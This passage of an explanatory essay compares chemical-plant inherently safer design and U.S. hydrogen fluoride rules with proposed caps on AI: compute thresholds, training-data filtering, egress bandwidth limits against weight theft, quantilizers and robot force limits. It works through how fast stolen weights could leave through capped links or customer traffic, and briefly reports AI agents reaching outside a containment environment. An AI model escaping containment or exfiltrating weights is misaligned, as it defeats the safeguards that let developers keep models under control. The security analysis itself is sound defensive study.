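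If 100 tonnes of acid escaped through a hole in a vessel, the additive would leave about 50 tonnes in the air, and sprays as effective as CITGO's would cut that to about 5. The rough limit of 50 tonnes holds whatever caused the hole, provided the mixture is right, but the further cut to 5 depends on the pumps working.

### Replacing the acid

Sulphuric acid boils at 290°C and forms no significant vapour cloud. A 1995 study by Quest Consultants, which CSB cites, modelled worst-case releases of both acids. Hydrogen fluoride remained life-threatening for 3.5 to 8.3 kilometres downwind, even with mitigation measures. No sulphuric acid release reached beyond about 95 metres. Switching to sulphuric acid would therefore remove most of the danger to neighbours, though it can still badly burn workers.

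The main drawback of sulphuric acid is that the process contaminates it much faster than hydrogen fluoride. A sulphuric acid unit typically needs about 9 kilograms of fresh acid for each barrel of alkylate, roughly a hundred times as much as a hydrogen fluoride unit. A unit making 25,000 barrels a day therefore needs about 225 tonnes of fresh acid daily, which takes eleven road tankers to deliver and nearly as many to remove once spent.

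Refineries can avoid the traffic by regenerating the acid on site, which means burning it to sulphur dioxide and converting that to sulphur trioxide. Both gases are toxic, but the plant uses them as it makes them, so it should hold much less of them than a refinery holds of hydrogen fluoride. The hazard remains where a plant stores oleum, which is sulphuric acid with extra sulphur trioxide dissolved in it. In 1993, a railway tank car leaked oleum at a chemical works in Richmond, California, and more than 20,000 people sought medical treatment.

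Newer catalysts avoid both acids. The table gives their status in October 2022.

| Option | Effect on a toxic cloud | Main drawback | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive in hydrogen fluoride | About half as much vapour | Large stock remains | Torrance, and Philadelphia until it closed |
| Sulphuric acid | Almost none forms | Much more acid to move or regenerate | Long established |
| Ionic liquid (a salt that is liquid at process temperature) | Negligible vapour from the catalyst | Short record at large scale | Chevron's Salt Lake City unit converted, Big West Oil's nearby unit converting; a rival version in several Chinese refineries |
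| Solid catalyst | No liquid acid to leak | Short record at large scale | A small Chinese unit since 2015 |

All four processes still handle tonnes of flammable gas, so none would have prevented the fire in Philadelphia.

Refiners and their critics disagree most sharply about the cost of conversion. Norton Engineering, working for the air-quality regulator in the Los Angeles area, estimated that a new sulphuric acid unit making 25,000 barrels a day would cost about $110 million, and a solid-catalyst unit about the same. The Torrance refinery, which PBF Energy bought in 2016, estimated that its own conversion would cost about $900 million. Some of the gap may come from what each figure includes, such as acid regeneration and fitting new equipment into a crowded site. Suppliers advertise conversions of existing units at 40 to 60% of the price of a new sulphuric acid unit.

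If capital costs a refiner 10% a year, the two estimates come to $11 million and $90 million annually. Torrance sells about 5 million gallons of petrol a day, so the conversion would add about 0.6 cents a gallon on the lower estimate and 5 cents on the higher, not counting any change in running costs. Drivers could afford even the higher figure. But a refiner that converted alone could not easily raise its prices while its competitors kept their old units, which is an argument for a rule that applies to all refiners.

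### Local and state rules

Contra Costa County, across the bay from San Francisco, adopted an industrial safety ordinance in 1998 after a series of refinery and chemical accidents. The ordinance requires plants to use inherently safer systems "to the greatest extent feasible" and to document their reasons for judging any such system infeasible. The city of Richmond, which is in the county but regulates its own industrial sites, later adopted a similar ordinance.

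The county has reported fewer serious accidents than in the 1990s. But the ordinance covers fewer than ten plants, so one accident can noticeably change the count, and other safety rules became stricter over the same period.

Richmond's version did not prevent a serious accident in August 2012, when a corroded pipe failed at Chevron's refinery. A cloud of hydrocarbon vapour engulfed 19 employees and then ignited, and they narrowly escaped serious injury. About 15,000 people sought medical treatment in the following weeks. The CSB concluded that a more thorough analysis could have shown the need for a steel that corrodes less. That steel would have made the leak less likely without reducing the amount that could escape, so even full compliance with a duty to use inherently safer design may not make the worst case less severe.

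After the Chevron fire, California adopted a rule in 2017 that requires refineries to analyze inherently safer options, document the analysis, and use those options as far as feasible. The Torrance refinery was still using hydrogen fluoride five years later. One estimate of the cost of replacing the acid is eight times another, so whether replacement is feasible is open to dispute. The Los Angeles regulator considered phasing out the acid, but in 2019 it accepted the refiners' offer of additional safeguards instead.

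New Jersey passed its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act after the Bhopal disaster, and since 2008 has required every plant covered by the act to review inherently safer technology. The owner has to report the findings and explain any rejection, but can keep the old process. According to the state's 2010 summary of the first reviews, roughly half of the plants planned at least one further measure. This suggests that compulsory reviews turn up options that companies had not pursued. The figure doesn't show how much the changes reduced the worst possible release, or which changes the companies would have made anyway.

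### The federal rule

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates about 140 toxic and flammable substances through its Risk Management Program, which applies when a process holds more than a threshold quantity of one of them. The threshold for hydrogen fluoride is 1,000 pounds. Ordinary sulphuric acid is not on the list, so refiners already have some incentive to switch to it. Since 2017 the agency has repeatedly changed its position on whether companies must also study safer alternatives.

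| Version | Duty to consider safer alternatives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills study them and judge whether they are practicable | Repealed before the deadline |
| December 2019 | None | In force until 2024 |
| March 2024 | Refineries and chemical plants study them; some must also adopt at least one safeguard | Deadline of 10 May 2027 |
| February 2026 (proposal) | Study only for new processes | Final rule expected in late 2026 |

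The 2017 rule came out a week before Donald Trump first took office. His administration delayed it, but a federal appeals court struck down the delay in August 2018 as "arbitrary and capricious". EPA then repealed most of the rule. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), a law firm's account of the changes, companies would have had until 2021 or 2022 to comply.

The 2024 rule went further than the 2017 one, but did not require any company to adopt an inherently safer process. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026), some plants, including refineries with hydrogen fluoride alkylation units, must assess whether such a process is practicable. They must then adopt at least one practicable passive measure, or active and procedural measures that protect equally well. A refiner could probably comply by adding barriers around its pumps.

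EPA published its proposal to undo most of this on 24 February 2026 and took comments until 10 April. Under the proposal, existing plants would no longer have to study safer alternatives. The change was still a proposal in July, according to SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), and Mondaq reports that EPA expected to issue the final rule late in the year. Until then, the May 2027 deadline stands. In its *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), the law firm Sidley expects lawsuits over the new version, as there were over each earlier one. Most of those cases are still pending but dormant.

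Refineries hardly ever build new hydrogen fluoride units, so a duty limited to new processes would leave out nearly all of the 46 refineries that CSB counted.

Companies also have a general legal duty to design and maintain a safe plant, and EPA's guidance recommends substituting less hazardous substances where possible. On 25 September 2026, EPA issued a final rule confirming that a plant's federal air permit does not have to cover this duty. National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review* (2026) explains that members of the public can petition EPA to object to such a permit. The duty still applies, but neighbours cannot enforce it through these petitions.

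### Whether the law should require it

Refiners argue that the owner of a plant knows it best. EPA took the same view in October 2019, less than four months after the Philadelphia explosion, when it declined CSB's request to update a 1993 study of hydrogen fluoride and told CSB that judgements about inherently safer technology are "situation-specific". If a refinery has no room for an acid plant and its road runs through a residential area, switching from hydrogen fluoride might increase the danger to the public by bringing in twenty tankers a day. Refiners can also point out that the Torrance refinery made about a fifth of southern California's petrol, so an order to convert would affect millions of people if it led the refinery to close.

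Refiners can also cite their safety record. In Philadelphia, the drainage system kept more than 98% of the acid out of a severe fire. ExxonMobil told Truthout that it met or exceeded the industry's standard for these units (*Federal Report Slams ExxonMobil for Safety Gaps in Refinery Explosion*). Claims Journal's *Federal Board Says 2015 California Refinery Blast Was Preventable* (2017) reported that the CSB did not recommend giving up the acid after the Torrance explosion, although protesters had demanded it.

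CSB argues that the safeguards are most likely to fail in the kind of accident refiners installed them for. After the Philadelphia accident, it asked EPA to require refineries with these units to study alternatives every five years. It also asked EPA to consider whether hydrogen fluoride presents an unreasonable risk under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which could lead to restrictions on its use. It asked the refining industry's standards body to require better protection for pump controls and backup power.

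Neighbours add that they did not choose the risk and cannot measure it. A 2005 study by the US Public Interest Research Group found seven refineries whose own estimates showed that a worst-case release of hydrogen fluoride could endanger more than a million people. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, says that more than 175 million Americans live under the threat of a chemical disaster of some kind. These totals count everyone within reach of a worst-case accident, however unlikely, and no single accident could harm them all. But residents of Torrance could not have checked the refinery's claims about its additive, because even a federal investigator needed a court order to see the data.

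The United Steelworkers, which represents many refinery workers, has campaigned for refiners to replace hydrogen fluoride because a leak would reach its members first. Workers also often know about small leaks and bypassed alarms that managers are unaware of. The 2024 rule gave workers more say in safety decisions, including the power to stop dangerous work. According to Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026), the new proposal would cut back these rights.

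EPA defends the proposal by noting that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the 2024 rule took effect. But the report that SEJ summarises found that releases that injured or killed people had risen by nearly 50% in recent years. The two counts probably cover different accidents and periods, and neither measures how likely a very large release is. If no American refinery has killed neighbours with hydrogen fluoride in 35 years, the rate of such disasters could still be as high as about one every 12 years (the 95% upper confidence limit).

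EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) also aims to remove burdens where no specific data show that the current rule reduces accidents. Such data could hardly exist for the duty to study alternatives, because EPA repealed the 2017 version before companies had to comply and the compliance deadline for the 2024 version has not yet arrived.

EPA's better argument is that companies should study alternatives while they are designing a process, because changing an old plant costs much more. That is a good reason not to order every refinery to convert, but a weaker reason to drop the study, which costs far less than a conversion and would require each refiner to put its estimate in writing, so a regulator could compare it with others. Chevron's conversion in Salt Lake City shows that a refiner can convert an existing unit, though that refinery is much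 smaller than Torrance.

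## Limits proposed for AI systems

Researchers have been trying to apply inherently safer design to AI for about ten years. Most of their proposals make failures less likely, and only a few limit the harm a failure could cause. Developers and regulators already use some of these limits, but others have only been proposed.

### Early attempts

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, made one of the first attempts to apply general safety strategies to machine learning, which fits a program to examples instead of having a programmer write its rules. He considered four strategies, including inherently safe design, which he illustrated with an airship filled with a gas other than hydrogen. To make machine learning inherently safer, he proposed using models simple enough for people to read and leaving out any input that does not help cause the outcome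 being predicted.

Suppose a hospital trains a program to spot pneumonia on X-rays, and its sickest patients were all scanned on one portable machine. The program may learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease, and would then fail at other hospitals. Doctors who can read the program's rules can notice this and remove the machine as an input. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, add that explaining a complex model afterwards does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses.

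This removes one source of error, but a missed case of pneumonia is as dangerous as before. The equivalent in a chemical plant would be simplification.

In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) argue that nobody can list everything that could go wrong with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, because the technology is new and attackers adapt. They offer more than 100 strategies that do not need probabilities, drawn from nuclear engineering, medicine and other fields. In an earlier study of one working system, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project.

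Most of the strategies that Gutfraind and Bier discuss in detail are safeguards, such as several different filters on a model's inputs and outputs. They mention bounding analysis, which looks for a worst case, only as one of several methods that are rare or new in AI. They also warn that overlapping safety systems can create new kinds of failure, as happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds that AI developers pay too little attention to designing hazards out.

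*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) argues that designers should look for hazards in the whole system around a model. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Dobbe suggests, as one remedy, using the car's vision system only in situations where its errors cannot create a hazard.

### Training compute

Developers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may still train and sell the model. The threshold works like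 the one in American chemical accident rules, which apply to a refinery once it holds 1,000 pounds of hydrogen fluoride.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Training each model took about 3.1 × 10^22 operations, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. At the same speed per chip, reaching the EU threshold would take more than four years on 128 chips and about three weeks on 10,000.

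Some campaigners want a treaty banning training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. A draft agreement published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, would set the limit at 10^24 operations. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a ceiling a thousand times higher, 10^27, and a limit on how fast a trained system may run. Committees have no equivalent of the spark test for determining how much computation is dangerous.

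A ceiling on compute limits what a model can do only if the compute needed for a given ability stays about the same, and that amount has been falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on language tests had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over two years. Later estimates vary widely. Aaron Scher, a researcher who favours a treaty, estimated that the compute needed had recently been falling by a factor in the tens each year. If it fell thirtyfold each year, a tenfold drop would take about eight months.

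These estimates are uncertain because developers rarely publish their training compute and researchers must compare models that differ in size, data and purpose. But even at the slowest estimated rate, efficiency gains would weaken a fixed limit within a few years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Such research would be much harder to police than large data centres, which need a lot of power and specialised chips.

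Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which a limit on training does not count. So the EU threshold seems reasonable as an easy way to decide which models deserve scrutiny, provided that the Commission keeps revising it, as it has the power to do. The Commission can also designate smaller models that it considers risky. A compute ceiling is much less effective at limiting harm, but it might delay new abilities, because the first model with a new ability usually takes far more compute than later ones.

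### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Kletz's rule that what you don't have can't leak suggests another limit. A developer could remove text on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns about that subject. This matters most for models whose weights (learned parameters) anyone can download. Users can retrain these models, and earlier methods of making them refuse or forget failed within a few hundred steps of further training.

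O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested the idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. They used fairly harmless scientific knowledge as a stand-in. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for 6,178 technical terms. It passed documents with fewer than two, which were more than 90% of the total.
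2. A small language model read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

The strict version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. A milder version used the second stage only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens of training text. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Every filter took less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Someone guessing at the biology questions would get about 25%.

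| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Weapons-related biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The strictly filtered model did no better than guessing on the second test, but on the first it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the advantage it kept may come from clues in the answer choices instead of knowledge of biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the test, so the team had removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, but some clues may have remained.

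In a trial on labelled documents, the filter's list of terms flagged 98% of those on the target subject, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. At that rate, if a million documents contained the dangerous knowledge, about 20,000 would get through. The labelled documents were mostly scientific papers, so the filter may miss more in forums or lecture notes.

The filtered models resisted retraining much better than models treated after training. They still scored well below the unfiltered model after as many as 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of weapons-related biology. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. The team acknowledges that this is not much in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. Good data may be harder to get than computing power. The dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to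 make.

The limit failed when the team supplied the missing knowledge. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and when each model received the abstract along with the question, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. A second method, circuit breaking, alters a trained model to scramble its processing of dangerous material, and models treated this way resisted the supplied passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

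*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a method that instead confines unwanted knowledge to one part of a model and then removes that part. It predicts the same weakness when an attacker supplies the knowledge. The weakness matters more as models gain the ability to search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information by searching gains little from a model that repeats it. This is true of a single fact, but less so if the model can combine and explain many documents that the person could not follow.

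Filtering whole documents also removes useful text, because an otherwise harmless document can contain a few dangerous lines. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens. *DETER* (2026), which covers later work, reports that this preserves more useful knowledge and becomes more effective as models grow. These results are encouraging because the models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and less capable than other open models of their size.

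Filtering training data works better for keeping facts out of a model than for preventing unwanted behaviour. Other teams found that removing toxic text from the data did not reliably make models harder to push into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude without having learned any particular fact.

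### Limiting the data that leaves a server

The weights of a large model are valuable to thieves, who could run the model without its developer's safeguards, but they are also very large files. In May 2025, when the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth suggests a theft. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that it would be very difficult to steal the weights before somebody noticed.

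A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Dividing that size by the transfer rate gives the time needed to move the model. A thief might first store each parameter in half a byte, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size and usually reduces the model's ability only a little. The rates below are illustrative.

| Capped rate (bits per second) | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 0.25 terabytes |
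|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 million | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 million | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 million | 93 days | 23 days |

The cap on the data rate still applies however the thief breaks in. But, like a thin tube in a chemical plant, it limits only how fast the contents escape. The amount of data stolen is limited only if someone notices and cuts the connection, or if the developer also caps the total.

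A cap on the data leaving a server must leave room for the text sent to customers, and a thief could use that capacity to steal model weights. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, count about 17 bits for each token of uncompressed text. A service that writes 100,000 tokens a second would send 1.7 million bits a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would need about 54 days to steal a terabyte. Rinberg and colleagues used another language model to compress chat text to about a tenth of its size. With that compression, a developer could lower the cap tenfold and serve the same customers, and the theft would take about a year and a half. Text compresses much better than weights do, although researchers are looking for more compressible forms of weights.

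Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much tighter limit, in which a large model answers only yes or no to questions from a small one. The small model tries a problem, asks ten questions about its own solution, and revises it. This corrected 7 to 38% of the answers that the small model had got wrong and the large one right on harder tests, and 23 to 72% on easier ones. Much of the gain came from the small model checking its own work. On school mathematics problems, it corrected 19% when it answered its own questions and 23% when the large model did. A developer could keep its most capable model behind such a connection, but customers would get noticeably worse answers.

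A bandwidth cap limits only what leaves through the monitored connection. A portable drive can hold a terabyte, so the developer must also control who can enter the building and copy files. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists bandwidth controls alongside requirements such as approval by two people, all meant to protect against attackers other than governments. Isolation can also fail in ways its designers did not expect. In July 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems from an environment meant to contain them.

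The cap protects the weights because they are large, but it would do little to stop harmful text. A thousand tokens of instructions take up about two kilobytes, which the slowest connection in the table could carry in 0.02 seconds.

### Quantilizers

Some AI systems choose the action with the highest predicted score. If the score is slightly wrong, a thorough search may find an action that scores well only because of the error. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer, which limits how hard a system searches.

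A quantilizer needs a baseline, a trusted source of actions such as a record of what people did in the same job. It ranks the baseline's actions by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. Actions that were more common in the baseline are more likely to be picked. If several actions tie at the cutoff, a version in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to how common they were.

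Let B(a) be the probability that the baseline takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q leaves a total probability of q, so the quantilizer has to divide by q to make the probabilities add up to 1. An action in the top fraction therefore has Q(a) = B(a)/q, and a discarded one has Q(a) = 0. For every action,

Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q

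Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any number from zero upwards. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm from the baseline)/q

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the baseline. Suppose a company's buyers mistakenly place an order that loses the company $10 million once in a million orders, for an expected loss of $10 an order. A quantilizer working from their records would have an expected loss of at most $1,000 an order and would place the disastrous order at most once in 10,000 orders. A system that always picks the highest-scoring order would place the disastrous one whenever it scored highest.

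The proof works for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has listed, because it doesn't depend on what c measures. A physical cap is similar in that respect. But the proof limits only the average harm, so the $10 million loss can still happen.

The bound also depends on knowing how harmful the baseline is. Showing with 95% confidence that disasters happen less than once in a million orders would take about three million past orders without one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where a trusted baseline would come from and how to estimate its expected error. It illustrates the method with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten, from which a random pick is very likely safe. It also notes that lowering q seems to improve performance but raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

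The bound weakens as the system takes more actions. If each order is a separate choice with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance over 1,000 orders is about 10%. The risk grows much faster when harm comes from a particular sequence of actions, such as opening an account, raising its limit and then emptying it, because each choice can make its step up to 100 times more likely than in the baseline, and these factors multiply. The table assumes the baseline would carry out the whole harmful sequence once in a billion attempts.

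| Steps in the sequence | Largest increase over the baseline | Upper limit on the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 100 million | 1 in 10 |
| 5 | 10 billion | None |

A designer can avoid this by having the system choose once among complete plans, which keeps the factor at 100. The baseline must then produce complete plans, and the system can do no better than a plan the baseline would produce about once in 100 tries. That may be good enough for purchasing, but it would rule out solving problems that people have never solved.

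Quantilizers remain mostly theoretical. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied the idea to systems that learn from faulty scores, but left open how such a system could set its own cutoff. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep the limit when it improves itself or builds another system.

### Robots that work beside people

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. One method it allows for robots working without a fence is to cap the force and pressure of any contact with a person. The limits come from a 2016 specification that the new edition absorbed, and are based largely on a German study in which researchers pressed instruments against 100 volunteers until they began to feel pain.

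A robot may press on a person's chest with at most 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and on the face with at most 65. In a brief collision where the person can move away, the limit for the chest doubles to 280 newtons. Designers turn this into a speed with

v = F/√(μk)

where F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of that part of the body. The term μ combines the moving mass of the robot (m₁) with that of the body part (m₂) as m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂). For the chest, the specification gives a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 15 kg, μ is 10.9 kg and the highest permitted speed is about 0.54 metres per second. The chest then absorbs about 1.6 joules, as much as a one-kilogram bag has after falling 16 centimetres.

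The cap covers every movement that an AI program might request, including those caused by a mistake or an attack. A light arm with weak motors cannot exceed the limit. A stronger arm needs a separate safety controller that measures force and speed and stops the motors if either exceeds the limit, so its cap holds only if this active safeguard works and the AI program cannot change its settings.

Installers have to check the finished workstation as well as the robot, because the tool affects the pressure on the body. A force of 140 newtons through a rounded pad may only press on the skin, but through a metal edge with an area of a tenth of a square centimetre, it produces 1,400 newtons per square centimetre, more than ten times the limit for the breastbone. The limits cover only contact with the robot and what it holds, so they would not stop a robot from poisoning a patient by filling a medicine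 bottle with the wrong drug.

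## What makes a physical cap work, and whether information has it

Engineers can cap a robot's force because they can measure it. A wrong name on a medicine label, by contrast, does harm through what somebody does after reading it. Physical caps have varied widely in how well they worked, and comparing them shows what a cap on information would need.

### The physical cases compared

| Case | What is capped | Source of the threshold | What enforces it | Joining parts | How it failed |
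|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | A vehicle's kinetic energy | Crash statistics, which disagree | Drivers, or a limiter in the vehicle | Both vehicles' speeds matter in a head-on crash | Drivers sped, and vehicles grew taller |
| Mine bells before 1914 | Battery voltage | A legal limit of 25 volts | Whoever installed the cells | Voltages add, but the current depends on the bell | Some bells ignited gas far below the limit |
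| Intrinsically safe circuits | Voltage, current and stored energy | Spark tests in the most easily ignited mixture | Resistors, diodes and an earth connection | Simple sums, with a few corrections | Loose earth wires; lithium cells that old rules overlooked |
| Flameproof enclosures | Flame leaving the casing | Explosion tests with gaps of different widths | A strong casing with narrow joints | One casing can raise the pressure in the next | Dirt in a joint, missing bolts |
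| Consumer electronics | What a source can deliver | Experiments on the body, and committee judgement | The design of the supply | Each source has its own class | Batteries released their energy internally |
| Chemical stocks | Tonnes of dangerous material | Models of how far a release spreads | Vessel sizes and delivery schedules | Tonnes add if one event opens every tank | Other substances on the site caused accidents |

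Intrinsic safety has the strongest cap. Its limits come from direct measurement, and engineers can add up a few numbers to check that parts from different makers are safe to connect. Four conditions make this possible.

1. The system cannot make more of the quantity. A circuit behind a resistor gets only the energy that passes through the resistor, and its coils and capacitors return no more than they stored. A lithium battery breaks this condition, because it carries its own energy.
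2. Harm needs at least a known amount. Laboratories have measured the weakest spark that ignites methane in air, at about 0.28 millijoules. A stock of toxic gas has no comparable safe size, so cutting it makes the worst accident smaller without making it harmless.
3. Nature sets the threshold, and nobody can easily move it. Methane ignites as readily now as it did in 1913, whereas carmakers can change the speed at which a pedestrian survives by raising their bonnets.
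4. Limits on separate parts combine by simple sums, as when a transmitter's capacitance adds to the cable's.

A physical cap also requires a gap between the amount that does useful work and the amount that does harm. A pressure transmitter needs at most 20 milliamperes, and a 28-volt circuit can carry 180 without igniting hydrogen. A coal-cutting motor has no such gap, so it needs a flameproof casing instead.

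No case meets the conditions perfectly. A leak of pure oxygen lowers the ignition energy of many gases, and the 1.5 safety factor exists because ignition near the threshold is a matter of chance. But there are few enough exceptions that a standard can list them.

### Capping the trigger instead of the damage

Intrinsic safety limits what can start an explosion but not the explosion's size. A cubic metre of air containing 9.5% methane releases about 3 megajoules when it burns, roughly ten billion times the energy of the weakest spark that can ignite it. Because that energy comes from the gas, a circuit barely able to ignite the mixture can cause the same explosion as a mains cable.

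A cap on one trigger also leaves other triggers in place. At Senghenydd, a safe bell would not have made an open lamp or sparks from falling rock less dangerous. But cutting a solvent stock from 100 tonnes to one limits the size of the fire, whatever lights it.

Capping the trigger works for gas because tests can find the weakest spark that will ignite it. A message is also a trigger. An email that tricks a clerk into transferring $10 million releases money already in the company's account. Limiting harm by limiting information would therefore require finding the weakest message that could cause the harm.

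### Testing information against the conditions

System-safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote in Communications of the ACM (2020) that software "does not release energy; it simply releases bits". Physical harm usually requires physical energy, and software does harm only through whatever it controls.

Information fails the first condition because people and programs can copy it almost effortlessly. Someone who shares a password still has it, unlike a circuit, which loses the energy it passes on. Shu and Wei (2026) base their argument on this property in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*. They define "deployment friction" as the cost of carrying out a decision reliably divided by the cost of producing it. The ratio was high for technologies such as nuclear power, which needed plants and specialists, but is falling for AI because a better model spreads as software. Dobbe describes a related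 problem that Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Designers assume that software has no physical constraints, so they keep adding to it until its complexity reaches the limit of what people can understand.

Harm also does not require a known amount of information, because bits measure the length of a message, not its consequences. A 64-bit password can open a bank's systems, while a terabyte of film, 125 billion times as long, may do no harm.

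*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. The information can be detailed data, such as a weapon blueprint, or only an idea, which may be all that "a suitably prepared developer requires". Just showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes others more likely to succeed in building one. Even pointing to published facts can add risk, because it saves an adversary from searching through many less promising options.

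These examples also show that the threshold depends on the receiver. Leveson gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. Unlike a gas, receivers can also lower the threshold on purpose. Two people who have agreed on a plan need only one bit, such as a lamp in a window, to start it.

A safety factor is hard to apply without a fixed threshold. Gutfraind and Bier point out that safety factors let engineers build lifts and aircraft without working out exactly how people will use them. They suggest that developers use a similar margin when choosing training data, to reduce the risk of copyright violations or deliberately corrupted data. But it is unclear what a margin of 1.5 would mean here, because there is no quantity to multiply.

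Pieces of information that are each within a limit can also do more harm together than separately. A computer that tries a million passwords a second would need about 585,000 years to try every 64-bit password, but only about 72 minutes if half the bits were already known. Two messages can also be harmless separately and harmful together. If one is a string of random digits and the other is a secret number with those digits added to it, neither alone reveals anything about the secret, but subtracting the first from the second reveals the secret.

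Leveson makes this point more generally, writing that showing each component to be safe in isolation does not prove that the whole system is safe. Intrinsic safety avoids this problem because certified devices affect each other only through a few electrical quantities, whereas two programs that exchange text can affect each other in far more ways.

The strongest argument against a cap on information is that a single bit may be enough to do harm, while an ordinary chatbot reply contains thousands, so any limit loose enough to be useful also permits harmful messages. As with the coal-cutting motor, the amount needed to be useful is already enough to be dangerous.

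### How much a short message can help

This argument is right about a universal threshold, but a limit on bits does limit how much help a message can give. Suppose somebody has a chance p of succeeding at a harmful act after receiving a message of k bits. There are 2^k possible messages. Without the message, the same person could pick one at random and act on it, and would pick the right one once in 2^k tries. So

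p ≤ 2^k × p₀

where p₀ is the best chance of success without the message. The table shows the result for someone whose unaided chance is one in a million.

| Message length | Largest possible increase | Upper limit on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 times | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 times | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 bits | About a million times | None |
| 64 bits | About 18 billion billion times | None |

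Like the proof for quantilizers, this result holds for every kind of harm and doesn't depend on how the person uses the message. It would apply to a powerful model that could answer only ten yes-or-no questions. Making success certain takes at least log₂(1/p₀) bits, where p₀ is the person's chance of success without help. That is 3 bits if the chance is one in eight and about 20 if it is one in a million.

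The minimum differs from person to person, and a developer rarely knows p₀ for the most capable user. The bound also weakens fast as messages accumulate. One ten-bit message can multiply the chance by about a thousand, so two can multiply it by about a million. Researchers in quantitative information flow, which measures how much a program reveals, have studied such combinations in detail. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives bounds on what combined channels can leak, with different results for channels that share an input and channels that don't.

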